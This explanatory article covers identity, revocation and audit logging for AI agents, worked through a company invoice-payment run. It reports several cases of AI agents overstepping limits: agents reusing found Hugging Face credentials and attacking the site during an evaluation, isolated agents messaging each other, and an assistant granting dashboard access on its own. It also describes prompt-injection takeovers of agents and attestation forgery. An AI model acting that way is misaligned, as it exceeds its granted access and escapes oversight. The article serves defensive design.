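A company that wants one agent to change suppliers' bank accounts and another to approve payments has to know whether two requests came from the same agent. But "the same agent" can mean several things:

| Level | In the invoice run | When the company needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, in one version | A version turns out to follow planted text unusually often |
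| Product | The company's invoice software, which the bank knows as one OAuth client | The bank decides whether to admit the company |
| Configured agent | invoice-payer, with its prompt and tools | The prompt contains a mistake |
| Instance | The payer that the harness started at 9:02 for S-117 | Planted text has taken over one payer |
| Session | The task and the context so far, which the harness can save and continue later | An auditor wants to know what the model had read before it requested a payment |

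Two payers can be the same agent on the first three levels and different agents on the last two. The company has to fix every payer if the prompt is wrong, but it should stop only the affected payer if planted text has taken one over.

The boundary between the last two levels isn't settled. Karl McGuinness, an independent identity specialist, has written two IETF drafts about instances. In a blog post about them, he says a user session isn't an instance, because it only connects a user to a running program. Yet both drafts list a session as an example of an instance. The distinction doesn't matter for a payer that starts, pays and stops, but it does once a harness saves an agent's context and continues it in another process.

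### Forty agents under one client identifier

Suppose all the sub-agents get proper OAuth tokens, each bound to its own key, through the company's single registration at the bank. The bank's log could look like this:

```
09:02:14  client=invoice-run  user=clerk-204  pay S-117  €480  key=9aBQ...
09:02:15  client=invoice-run  user=clerk-204  pay S-203  €310  key=Tm4x...
09:02:15  client=invoice-run  user=clerk-204  pay S-117  €480  key=9aBQ...
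```

The tokens are much safer than a shared API key, but the bank still has only one client to make rules for. If the bank allows that client 100 requests a minute and one reader gets stuck in a loop that sends 95, the other 40 agents have to share the remaining five. If the bank blocks the client, it stops every agent. It also can't give payers and readers different limits unless their tokens contain different permissions.

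McGuinness describes an invented but plausible breach in which one copy of a vendor's planning agent sends 80,000 customer records to an outsider. The user approved the access, the token is valid and the key matches. The customer can tell which product acted and for whom, but not which of the vendor's thousands of running copies did it or whether another agent started that copy. The customer may therefore have to choose between disabling the whole product and leaving a hijacked copy running.

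The key hashes in the log partly separate the copies. The first and third payments above came from the same key, so they look like one payer paying the same invoice twice. McGuinness objects that a key hash isn't a name, that any process can generate a key, and that usually nobody has a table linking short-lived programs to their keys. The last objection is weaker for a company that runs its own harness, because the harness can save each payer's key hash when it starts the payer. That takes a few lines of code and may be all a small system needs, but the bank would have to ask the company for the table.

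Another way to tell copies apart is to register each one as a separate client, but McGuinness calculates that 1,000 agents that each start five sub-agents a day would create about 1.8 million registrations a year. The bank would also no longer be able to tell which product each client belonged to.

The problem is older than AI agents. In November 2010, Richer proposed two request parameters to distinguish copies of one OAuth client, mainly to help users recognise them. A message from the OAuth group's 2013 discussion, *Client Instances of An Application*, quotes Derek Atkins as preferring that each copy have its own identifier and secret. Large software companies have meanwhile used private solutions. According to McGuinness, Microsoft uses a small set of client registrations for Office on millions of devices and tells the devices apart using its own signals, which other companies' services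 don't receive through OAuth.

### How an instance gets into the token

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, proposes keeping one client registration and adding a signed statement about the running copy. An instance issuer, which can be a SPIFFE system, makes this statement. The July draft *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds details for AI agents, such as which model they use. For the orchestrator, the two drafts together work like this:

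1. The company lists its instance issuer in its client registration, under the name instance_issuers. It does this once.
2. The clerk approves the invoice run. Her approval covers the client as a whole, so she never has to approve single instances.
3. The harness starts the orchestrator, which gets its own key pair.
4. The instance issuer checks what is running, for instance through attestation, and chooses an identifier for this instance. It signs a statement that contains the identifier, the client and a hash of the public key.
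5. The orchestrator's harness sends this statement to the authorization server. It also authenticates the client in the usual way and proves that it holds the private key.
6. The server checks that the client's registration lists this issuer, that the signature is valid, that the statement is for this client, and that nobody has used it before.
7. The server returns an access token that contains the instance's identifier and works only with the same key.

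The statement in step 4 could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/invoice-run.json",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "agent_instance_id": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417",
  "agent_model": { "id": "urn:example:model:atlas", "version": "7.3" },
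  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "jti": "c41d07",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of the orchestrator's public key>" }
}
```

The identifier appears in both sub and agent_instance_id as a simple check for mistakes, and the server must reject the statement if the two differ. The agent_model field is optional.

If the orchestrator works for the clerk, the access token identifies her as the subject and the instance as the actor:

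```json
"sub": "clerk-204",
"act": {
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
}
```

If the orchestrator works on the company's own behalf, no user is involved. The instance then becomes the subject, and the token has no act field:

```json
"sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417",
"sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
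```

A payment system that looks up people's limits under sub therefore has to check sub_profile too, since it may find an agent there.

When the orchestrator starts a payer, the payer gets its own key and its own signed statement. It presents this statement in a token exchange, and the server adds the payer to the chain of actors:

```json
"sub": "clerk-204",
"act": {
  "sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/payer-7c1e",
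  "act": {
    "sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417"
  }
}
```

The server may add an agent to the chain only if that agent has presented its own statement. A hijacked payer therefore can't hide by starting a sub-agent, because the payer's identifier stays in the sub-agent's token. This applies only to sub-agents that obtain their tokens by exchange. If the payer lets another program use its token and key, the chain doesn't show that program. The profile also doesn't restrict which agents may start others, so the company has to set that rule on its authorization server.

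With these tokens, the bank could limit each instance's requests separately and record which payer scheduled the €480 payment.

### Who vouches for the instance

The scheme depends on the instance issuer, which is usually part of the same platform that runs the agents. McGuinness writes that the issuer's statement then reflects the platform's own records, and that a service must not treat its information about the model as independently verified. Evidence from secure hardware can strengthen the statement, as can using an issuer that doesn't belong to the platform's operator. A company that rents agents from a vendor could in principle be that issuer, if the vendor gives it enough access to check what is running.

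An issuer can also defeat the scheme by giving many agents the same identifier. The authorization server would accept the signatures and could not detect the problem. The company could easily cause this by accident. The first draft allows SPIFFE credentials as instance statements, and payers that share a SPIRE registration entry also share an identifier.

*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes another way for clients to obtain the statements. Each client instance gets a statement bound to its key, which it can use to prove that it is genuine. The OAuth group has adopted this draft, so it is further along than McGuinness's, but McGuinness points out that it doesn't define how the instance should appear in the access token. The agent profile can add its fields to these statements too. The client then has less control, because the authorization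 server decides which issuers to trust and the client's own list doesn't apply.

In the agent profile's worked example, the signed statement lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 30. In the invoice run, that token would stay valid for 28 minutes after its payer finished, so the company should choose a much shorter lifetime. An instance identifier shows which hijacked payer misused its access but, like a certificate, doesn't prevent the misuse.

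### Software or instance: the discussion in November

Neither of McGuinness's drafts is a standard. The agent profile is still in its first version, which expires on 5 January 2027. It builds on *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, which the IETF's record lists as replaced by draft-mcguinness-oauth-client-instance-id, so builders should take their field names from the successor. The older draft avoided adding a new instance identifier to the protocol's messages, but the successor may add one, judging by its name.

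In the OAuth group's September 2025 chat, published by the IETF (2025), McGuinness asked how an instance could keep its identity when its key changes. Notes from June, published by the IETF (2026), record a question about whether the group could "collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done". They also describe the client instance draft as somewhat different because it separates an instance's identifier from its class's identifier. Flanagan (2026) writes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group used a series of meetings in September to re-examine old assumptions, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement.

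In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the session covered the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. Flanagan thinks the field hasn't been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. She also asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent created. She doesn't mention an agreed answer.

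Flanagan argues that the information a service needs depends on why it needs it, and that sometimes it doesn't need to identify the agent. To recover a mistaken payment, a bank needs to know which company is liable. To stop a faulty payer, it needs to identify the instance. To decide whether to allow a payment, it mostly needs to check the permission. This seems a better starting point than putting every level of identity in every token, which also reduces privacy.

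The June suggestion to use only WIMSE identities would work for calls inside the company, where the payment system can read a payer's certificate directly. At the bank, a certificate doesn't show which customer approved the run. The client instance draft puts the client, the user and the instance in one token, which is the best argument for a separate standard.

### Why behaviour can't separate copies

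A service without instance identifiers can't use behaviour to tell two copies of a model apart, because the copies have the same weights. The weights and the context determine how likely each possible output is, and the software that runs the model then picks one, usually with some randomness.

Suppose payers A and B have the same weights W and the same context C, and one of them requests a payment. The output is evidence for A over B only if A was more likely to produce it:

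```
P(output | A)     P(output | W, C)
-------------  =  ----------------  =  1
P(output | B)     P(output | W, C)
```

The ratio is 1 for every possible output, so the outputs give the payment system no evidence of which payer wrote them, however many it collects. The two payers may write different text because of randomness, but they have no difference in style that would distinguish them.

Different answers to the same prompt do not necessarily come from different agents. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because of how the server grouped its calculations, which normally depends on how busy it is. After the researchers changed the software so that the grouping no longer affected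 the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In practice, the payers' contexts differ because one works on S-117 and the other on S-203. Their outputs therefore differ too, but the difference shows which task an agent has rather than which instance it is. Anyone who gives another copy the same context gets an agent that behaves the same way.

The harness could put a secret password in each payer's context and ask for it later. Two copies would then behave differently, but only because they hold different passwords. Each password is a bearer credential, which the model might disclose to a supplier who plants a request for it. A private key also distinguishes the copies and is safer because the harness can keep it away from the model.

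### What model fingerprints can show

Although behaviour can't separate copies of one model, it can often separate different models. A model fingerprint is a pattern in outputs that helps an outsider recognise the model. In *LLMmap*, published in 2025, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese sent applications a few chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models. With eight questions, their method distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, even without access to the application's own prompt.

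*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares samples from a commercial service with samples from the published weights that the service is supposed to run. The researchers tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 produced outputs that didn't match those from Meta's weights. A service may have compressed the weights to save money or changed its settings, so a mismatch isn't necessarily fraud.

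Both methods identify a model rather than a particular copy of it. The company could use them to check occasionally whether a vendor still runs the model it promised. But all 40 sub-agents would have the same fingerprint, and so would a fraudster's program if it used the same model. A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, which helps to prove later that someone copied the weights, but every copy would give the same answer.

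Fingerprints are also weak evidence when someone is trying to deceive the tester. A vendor that recognises the test questions can send them to the promised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A fraudster can place a program between the tester and a genuine model and forward the model's answers. The published accuracy figures are for models that have since been replaced, so a tester has to build new fingerprints regularly.

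### What hardware can show

Hardware attestation can connect an instance to a key. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's other software can't read. For a payer, it could work like this:

1. The processor loads the payer's harness into the isolated part and computes a hash of the code.
2. The harness generates a key pair there, and the private key never leaves.
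3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash of the code and a hash of the public key.
4. The instance issuer checks the processor's signature and compares the code's hash with the approved version.
5. It gives the payer an identifier tied to that key.

Two payers that run the same code have the same code hash. They differ only in their secret keys, and the hardware shows where each key is. In McGuinness's profile, only the authorization server receives the detailed report. It can give services a rough indication of how strong the evidence is, but must not forward the report.

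Attestation reports can be forged. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that isn't running in a protected environment. The attack can also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. It requires physical access to the machine, so it matters less in a well-guarded data centre than on hardware the suspected attacker owns.

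Neither SPIRE's checks nor even a sound report on the harness covers a model on another company's servers or the text the model reads. A separate report from the model's server could at least confirm which weights the server loaded.

### Shared processes, copied keys, forks and swapped models

If all 41 agents run in one process, the harness can still ask for a separate identifier and key for each. This makes it easier to trace ordinary mistakes, such as a reader agent repeating the same request hundreds of times. But an attacker who takes over the process can use any of the keys, and so can choose which agent to blame. A service should therefore treat the identifiers as the harness's own record of which agent made a request, not as proof.

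If a thief copies a payer's private key and its current signed statement, the thief can act as that payer until those credentials expire. No signature check can distinguish the two, because both use the same key. A service can detect the copy only by its effects. For example, the payer could include a counter in each signed request. If the real payer has sent request 7 and the thief then sends another request 7, the repeated number shows that two programs are using the key. The payment system still can't tell which is genuine, so it should stop both.

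Stealing a user's login to the agent platform can be worse, because the thief can then have the platform create new agents in that user's name, each with a valid key and identifier. McGuinness recommends that issuers record each instance and limit how many each account can create.

**A forked or resumed agent.** Suppose the harness saves a payer's context at 9:03, just after the model decides to pay €480 but before it sends the request. The payer's machine then fails, and the harness resumes the agent from the saved context on another machine. Under McGuinness's rule, the agent can keep its identifier and get a new key, as in the profile's example of a session that moves between machines, so the payment system's records for this payer continue without a break.

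If the first machine had only lost its connection for a moment, the payer has now forked into two with the same history, and each is about to send the payment. The profile requires an identifier to be unique among running instances, so they can't both keep it. The original can keep the identifier, and the copy needs a new one with a record of where the copy came from. If nobody can tell which is the original, both should get new identifiers.

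New identifiers don't prevent the double payment, though, and may make it more likely. The two requests appear to come from different payers, so the payment system is less likely to treat the second as a repeat. The number used to detect repeats must therefore belong to the invoice rather than the instance. A saved copy of an agent also shouldn't contain its private key, because every instance started from that copy would have the same key.

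If the service that runs the payer's model fails at 9:03, the harness may switch to another model with the same context. Under McGuinness's profile, the instance keeps its identifier. If the harness has changed the instance's main model, the issuer must sign a new statement before the instance gets any more tokens. If the harness uses another model only for single steps, the old statement remains valid.

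This distinction is hard to apply to short-lived agents. A payer might make only one important decision, and the backup model might make it even though the payer's token lists the main model. Tokens that the authorization server issued before a change also keep the old model's name until they expire, and the server can't detect when an issuer fails to report a change. A bank that allows payments only from certain models is therefore relying on the company to report changes promptly and honestly.

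Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for a related risk, in which an agent's abilities change but its permissions don't. After a swap, a weaker model may follow planted instructions that the original would have ignored, while a stronger one may use a tool in ways nobody considered when approving it.

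### When a new identity is due

These cases are difficult because the people who design such systems don't agree on what has to stay the same for an agent to be the same agent:

| A new identity is due when | After a key change | After a restart from saved context | For a forked copy | After a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key changes | New | New, unless the key was saved | Same, if the key was copied | Same |
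| The process changes | Same | New | New | Same |
| The task or session changes | Same | Same | New, because identifiers must be unique | Same |
| The model or prompt changes | Same | Same | Same | New |

Identifying an agent by its key is the simplest rule because it needs no issuer to choose names. McGuinness rejects it because routine key changes would split one agent's records in two. That is a serious problem for an agent that runs for months. But a payer that runs for two minutes will rarely change its key, so a key would work almost as well as an identifier for the invoice run, as long as the harness keeps the table that links keys to payers.

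The process rule suits security staff, who have to find and stop a program. The session rule suits auditors, who want the whole history of a decision even if it spans two machines. The July profile is closest to the session rule. Changing the identity whenever the model changes suits someone who has tested a particular model and approved it for payments, because the test results don't apply to another model.

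No single identifier can satisfy all of them. The company should give each running payer an identifier and record the session, model version, prompt version and parent alongside it, so an auditor can search by whichever one matters. After a model swap, the payer can keep its name but should lose its permission to pay until the company's rules allow the new model. If the agent only runs for two minutes, stopping it and starting another is even simpler.

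Recording every instance separately also helps when agents affect each other unintentionally, so it is worth doing even when they aren't meant to have any contact. METR, an organisation that studies AI risks, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

### One party with many identities

Recording instances correctly doesn't show how many independent parties control them. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, usually to gain votes or get around limits. John Douceur named the attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority that checks identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly computing power is divided and how well the parties coordinate.

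Suppose five companies share a list of suppliers' bank accounts, and their agents vote on every new account. A fraudster controls one of the five companies and wants to add a false account:

| How the list counts votes | Against | For | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent from each company votes | 4 | 1 | Rejected |
| The fraudster starts four more agents, and every agent has a vote | 4 | 5 | Accepted |
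| The same nine agents vote, but each company has one vote | 4 | 1 | Rejected |

The fraudster needs one more agent than there are honest voters. Starting four agents takes seconds, and each can have its own genuine key, certificate and instance identifier. The list would make the attack easier if every instance identifier on it counted as a voter.

A system should count whatever is hard to duplicate, such as registered companies or verified customers, rather than agent instances. This makes it harder to get around a limit by adding copies, but a fraudster can still register five companies. Payment limits for each instance and budgets for each agent both fail because the orchestrator can always start more instances.

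### Separate credentials, shared mistakes

Forty agents can share a weakness even if they belong to an honest company. Suppose the company uses three copies of one model to check each change of bank details, and a majority decides. Each copy has its own certificate and approves 10% of fraudulent changes.

If the three make their mistakes independently, at least two of them are wrong in

```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028
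```

or 2.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the two extra checks have achieved nothing. Suppose instead that half of each copy's mistakes come from documents that mislead all three, and the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases, more than twice the rate for independent checkers.

Copies of one model are likely to be near the bad end of this range when they read the same document. They have the same weights, so wording that misleads one will often mislead the others. Randomness in the outputs makes some of their mistakes independent, but this offers little protection if a fraudster has found wording that works nearly every time.

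Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same design, made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

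*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave better scores to models that resembled them. A second copy of the same model might therefore review a paying agent's request too leniently.

These studies used test questions, and Kim and colleagues also used job applications, so the 60% figure can't be applied directly to invoices. The models have also changed since. The results are still a good reason not to treat agreement among several models as several independent opinions, and the case against counting copies of one model separately is stronger.

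The company's second check is more useful if the second checker gets different information from the first. One checker could read the supplier's letter about its new bank account, while the other compares the new account with a bank's record of the account holder without seeing the letter. Text planted in the letter then can't reach the second checker, even if both run the same model. Ordinary code could also make this comparison, which would leave no model to mislead. For a large payment, a clerk could also call the supplier at a phone number already on file.

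## Ending an agent's access and keeping a record of what it did

If the clerk learns by phone that the letter about a supplier's new bank account was forged, the company has to stop every agent acting on the letter. It can wait for the agents' credentials to expire, or it can revoke (cancel) them early. It can also have the payment system check with the authorization server on every request that the token is still valid, which is called introspection in OAuth.

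| | Expiry | Revocation | Check on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the access? | The expiry time in the token | A message to each service | The authorization server's next answer |
| How long can a thief continue? | Until the token expires | Until someone detects the theft and the message arrives | Until someone detects the theft and tells the authorization server |
| What extra work does it cause? | None | Services have to receive messages and remember revoked tokens | One extra request per call |
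| What if the authorization server fails? | Issued tokens work until they expire | New revocations don't reach the services | Every call fails, unless the service accepts unchecked tokens |

If each of the 40 sub-agents makes ten tool calls, checking every call adds 400 requests to the run, which any authorization server can handle. A platform running 30,000 two-minute agents at once, each also making ten calls, would need 2,500 checks a second. The company could reasonably check every payment this way and rely on credential expiry for invoice reads.

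### How long access outlives the agent

If each agent gets one token when it starts, the leftover exposure is:

```
number of tasks × (credential lifetime − task length)
```

The result is in agent-minutes, each of which is one minute in which a finished agent's credential still works. For the 40 two-minute sub-agents, it depends on the lifetime like this:

| Credential lifetime | Leftover exposure per run |
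|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40 × 3 = 120 agent-minutes |
| 15 minutes | 40 × 13 = 520 agent-minutes |
| 1 hour | 40 × 58 = 2,320 agent-minutes |

*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains several identity standards, reports that the foundation's members have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents. Such a token lasts about 86,000 times as long as an agent that runs for two minutes. The foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes.

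The formula measures time rather than harm, so it gives the two payers' 26 agent-minutes the same weight as the rest of the 520, though they matter far more. The formula also assumes that a thief can use the token. If the token is bound to a key and the harness deletes the key when the agent stops, the leftover token is useless to anyone who didn't copy the key earlier.

A much larger figure comes from Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog. Artis assumes 100 agents running at once, two-minute tasks, 15-minute tokens and 1,000 cycles a day, and arrives at 21,666 agent-hours of leftover exposure a day:

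```
100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours
```

But a day has only 1,440 minutes, so 720 two-minute cycles fit into it if they run one after another:

```
100 × 720 × 13 minutes = 936,000 minutes = 15,600 hours
```

The company would need about 139 agents running at once, not 100, to fit in 1,000 cycles, so the published figure is 39% too high for the stated assumptions. The argument still holds after this correction, because at any moment 650 valid tokens would be left over from finished agents, compared with 100 in use.

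### Credentials that end with the task

Artis proposes a broker, a service that issues a credential for each task. For one payer it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator's harness starts the payer and asks the broker for permission to pay S-117.
2. The broker compares the request with a ceiling, the most that this application may ever grant.
3. It issues a token for this task only. The token is bound to the payer's key and lasts five minutes by default.
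4. If the task takes longer, the payer can renew the token with the same or narrower permissions. The broker logs each renewal and allows only a limited number.
5. When the task ends, the credential ends too, and nobody reuses the payer's identity.

Step 5 is difficult because the broker sets a signed token's expiry time when it issues the token, before anyone knows when the task will end. If a two-minute task gets a five-minute token, the token stays valid for three minutes after the task ends, which for Artis's 100 agents still adds up to 3,600 agent-hours a day. To bring that leftover time near zero, as Artis promises, the harness has to delete the key or tell the broker to revoke the token as soon as the payer finishes. A crashed harness can't do either, so the token still needs an early expiry time.

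Artis wrote the design that the post recommends and gives no test results for it. According to the post, a revocation takes effect in under 30 seconds. That is fast for an employee's account, but a payer that schedules one €480 payment every six seconds could move €2,400 in that time.

A token with a very short lifetime can expire before the harness confirms what the agent did. Suppose a payment agent's token lasts two minutes and the model responds slowly. The payment system accepts a payment one second before the token expires, and the harness's request for confirmation arrives one second after. The harness receives an error and can't tell whether the payment went through. If it starts a new agent to try again, the company may pay twice.

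The harness can avoid most such cases by checking the token's remaining lifetime before each payment and renewing the token if little is left. The payment system should also finish any payment it accepted while the token was valid. The company should choose the token lifetime based on measured running times. If 99% of sub-agents finish within three minutes, a three-minute token would leave only about 40 agent-minutes per run, and about 100 of the year's 10,000 sub-agents would have to renew.

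A hijacked payer can also renew its token, so the limit on renewals matters. With a five-minute token and at most two renewals, the payer's access ends after 15 minutes even if nobody notices the attack.

### Revoking a hijacked payer

Suppose planted text takes over the payer for S-117, whose token is valid until 9:04. A revocation could go like this:

1. At 9:02:14, the payment system refuses a payment to an account that isn't on file and alerts the company's monitoring software.
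2. The monitoring software tells the harness, which stops the payer and attaches no more credentials to its calls.
3. The authorization server marks the payer as revoked and refuses to renew or exchange its tokens.
4. The authorization server sends a signed message to every service that subscribes to such messages.
5. The payment system checks the signature, closes the payer's connections and deletes any cached decision about it.
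6. The harness looks up which agents the payer had started and repeats the procedure for them.
7. The harness cancels any other credentials that the payer had obtained.

Step 1 happened quickly because the payment system had a list of accounts to check. Detection can easily take longer than the agent's lifetime. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Biometric Update reports that the agents had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in METR's investigation took part. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If misuse by a two-minute payment agent is discovered a week later, revoking its expired token achieves nothing,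 and only steps 6 and 7 still matter.

For step 4, Kasselman and colleagues suggest the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security events between organisations' systems. The message could contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "iat": 1796115736,
  "jti": "e5f0a2",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
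    "sub": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/payer-7c1e"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796115735,
      "initiating_entity": "policy"
    }
  }
}
```

The sub_id field identifies the payer, and the long URL is the standard's name for a revoked session. Other event types cover milder cases, such as a change in risk level, where a service might reduce the payer's access without ending it.

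A cached decision can let an agent keep acting after its access has been revoked. Suppose a gateway saves time by remembering for 60 seconds that payer-7c1e may make payments. That is half the payer's lifetime and long enough for ten payments. Kasselman and colleagues forbid a service from using cached decisions or tokens after it receives a revocation notice. They require it to act "without undue delay", but set no time limit in seconds. Subscribing to the notices is optional, and the rule doesn't help if a notice gets lost. The gateway should therefore cache payment permissions for at most a few seconds.

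#### Sub-agents

Artis describes four levels of revocation, which fit the invoice run well:

| What to revoke | When the company would do it |
|---|---|
| One token | A payer's token turns up in a log file |
| All of one agent's tokens | Planted text takes over one payer |
| All tokens for one task | Several agents have read the forged letter about S-117 |
| All tokens in a delegation chain | Planted text takes over the orchestrator, so all 41 agents are suspect |

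Ending a parent's token doesn't normally end the tokens exchanged from it, so the last level requires a record of which agent started which. The authorization server should refuse the orchestrator any further token exchanges before the harness lists and revokes its sub-agents. Otherwise, a hijacked orchestrator can start new sub-agents while the harness is revoking the listed ones.

Artis also proposes that services be able to verify a delegation chain offline. This makes checks faster and keeps them working during an outage, but a service that checks only offline won't detect that part of the chain has been revoked.

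#### Credentials the agent has already obtained

Kasselman and colleagues let an agent exchange its main credential for secondary ones, for instance to use an older system that doesn't accept certificates. If the payer has obtained an access token from the bank, the company's authorization server can't cancel it. Unless the bank also accepts revocation notices, a one-hour token works until about 10:02, even though the payer stopped at 9:02.

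An agent may leave behind a logged-in session, a secret URL or an account it created. The Kantara Initiative lists such orphaned identities and dormant credentials as risks. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is "a long-lived secret by another name".

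Thakker prefers a proxy that verifies the agent, obtains a short-lived credential for each call and attaches it to the outgoing request. This makes step 7 much easier, because the payer never holds the secondary credentials and the company can cut off access in one place. Using a proxy also concentrates the risk. The proxy still has to use a separate credential for each agent, and a vault on the same machine as the agent offers little protection against someone who takes over that machine.

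### The Drift token thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belonged to the software company Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift to copy data from these accounts:

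| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code |
| Later | They get into Drift's cloud systems and take its customers' tokens |
| 8 to at least 18 August | They use the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |

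Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers used Drift's tokens directly, so they didn't need to mislead its model.

Short-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have been enough, since an attacker with a refresh token may be able to get new ones. Key-bound tokens would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the attackers couldn't reach. Okta, an identity company, reported that an older defence, an IP allowlist, kept the attackers out of its Salesforce account.

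Revoking Drift's tokens didn't end the danger, because the attackers searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other services. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from its account and replaced them all. A company that revokes a hijacked agent's token should likewise check whether the invoices and emails the agent read contained any passwords.

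### What a log entry has to contain

Months after the payer has gone, an auditor may ask who tried to pay €480 to a stranger, for whom, and under which permission. The payment system could have recorded the attempt like this:

```json
{
  "number": 58213,
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:02:14Z",
  "agent": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/payer-7c1e",
  "started_by": "https://issuer.example.com/instances/orch-0417",
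  "user": "clerk-204",
  "action": "schedule payment",
  "values": { "invoice": "INV-8841", "supplier": "S-117",
              "amount_eur": 480, "account": "<account number>" },
  "token_id": "9b1f6c2e",
  "permission": "pay S-117, up to EUR 500",
  "policy_version": "payments-12",
  "decision": "refused: account not on file",
  "previous_hash": "<hash of entry 58212>"
}
```

The agent and started_by fields show who acted, and the user field shows on whose behalf. The entry should include the full permission and the policy version, because by the time someone reads the entry, the token will have expired and the company may have changed the payer role. Kasselman and colleagues advise against logging whole tokens, and the token's ID is enough to find the token in the authorization server's records.

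The payment system doesn't need to record the session, model version or prompt version, because the harness records them under the same instance identifier. The harness should also save the invoice that the payer read. Artis's design logs hashes of such content and never the raw prompts or outputs. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved invoice is the one the payer read, but can't recover an unsaved invoice from its hash.

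Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company's assistant that could file requests for access to dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If such an assistant uses a shared administrator account, the log shows a valid grant by that account, and nobody can find out later who wanted it or whether anyone approved it.

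The article recommends recording the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action before the agent may act. If the user has to approve, the record should also contain what she saw on the screen. The approval should require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov doubts that a passkey is enough, because it doesn't prove that a human used it. He recommends a live face scan, which iProov sells. For the clerk, a passkey on her own phone seems sufficient as long as no agent can control the phone.

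No common format exists yet for records of what an agent did. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST described his organisation's work on agent identity at a conference this autumn. Biometric Update concludes from his talk that the industry still has to work out what evidence to require and when. Flanagan mentions that the IETF's November meeting included a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority.

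### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who wants to hide the attempted theft might change the account number in entry 58213 to the supplier's real one. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that such a change leaves a visible trace. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the payment system computes a hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

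```
h(58213) = SHA-256(entry 58213 + h(58212))
```

Entry 58214 contains the hash of entry 58213. If someone changes entry 58213, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Changing entry 58214 to match only moves the mismatch to the next entry.

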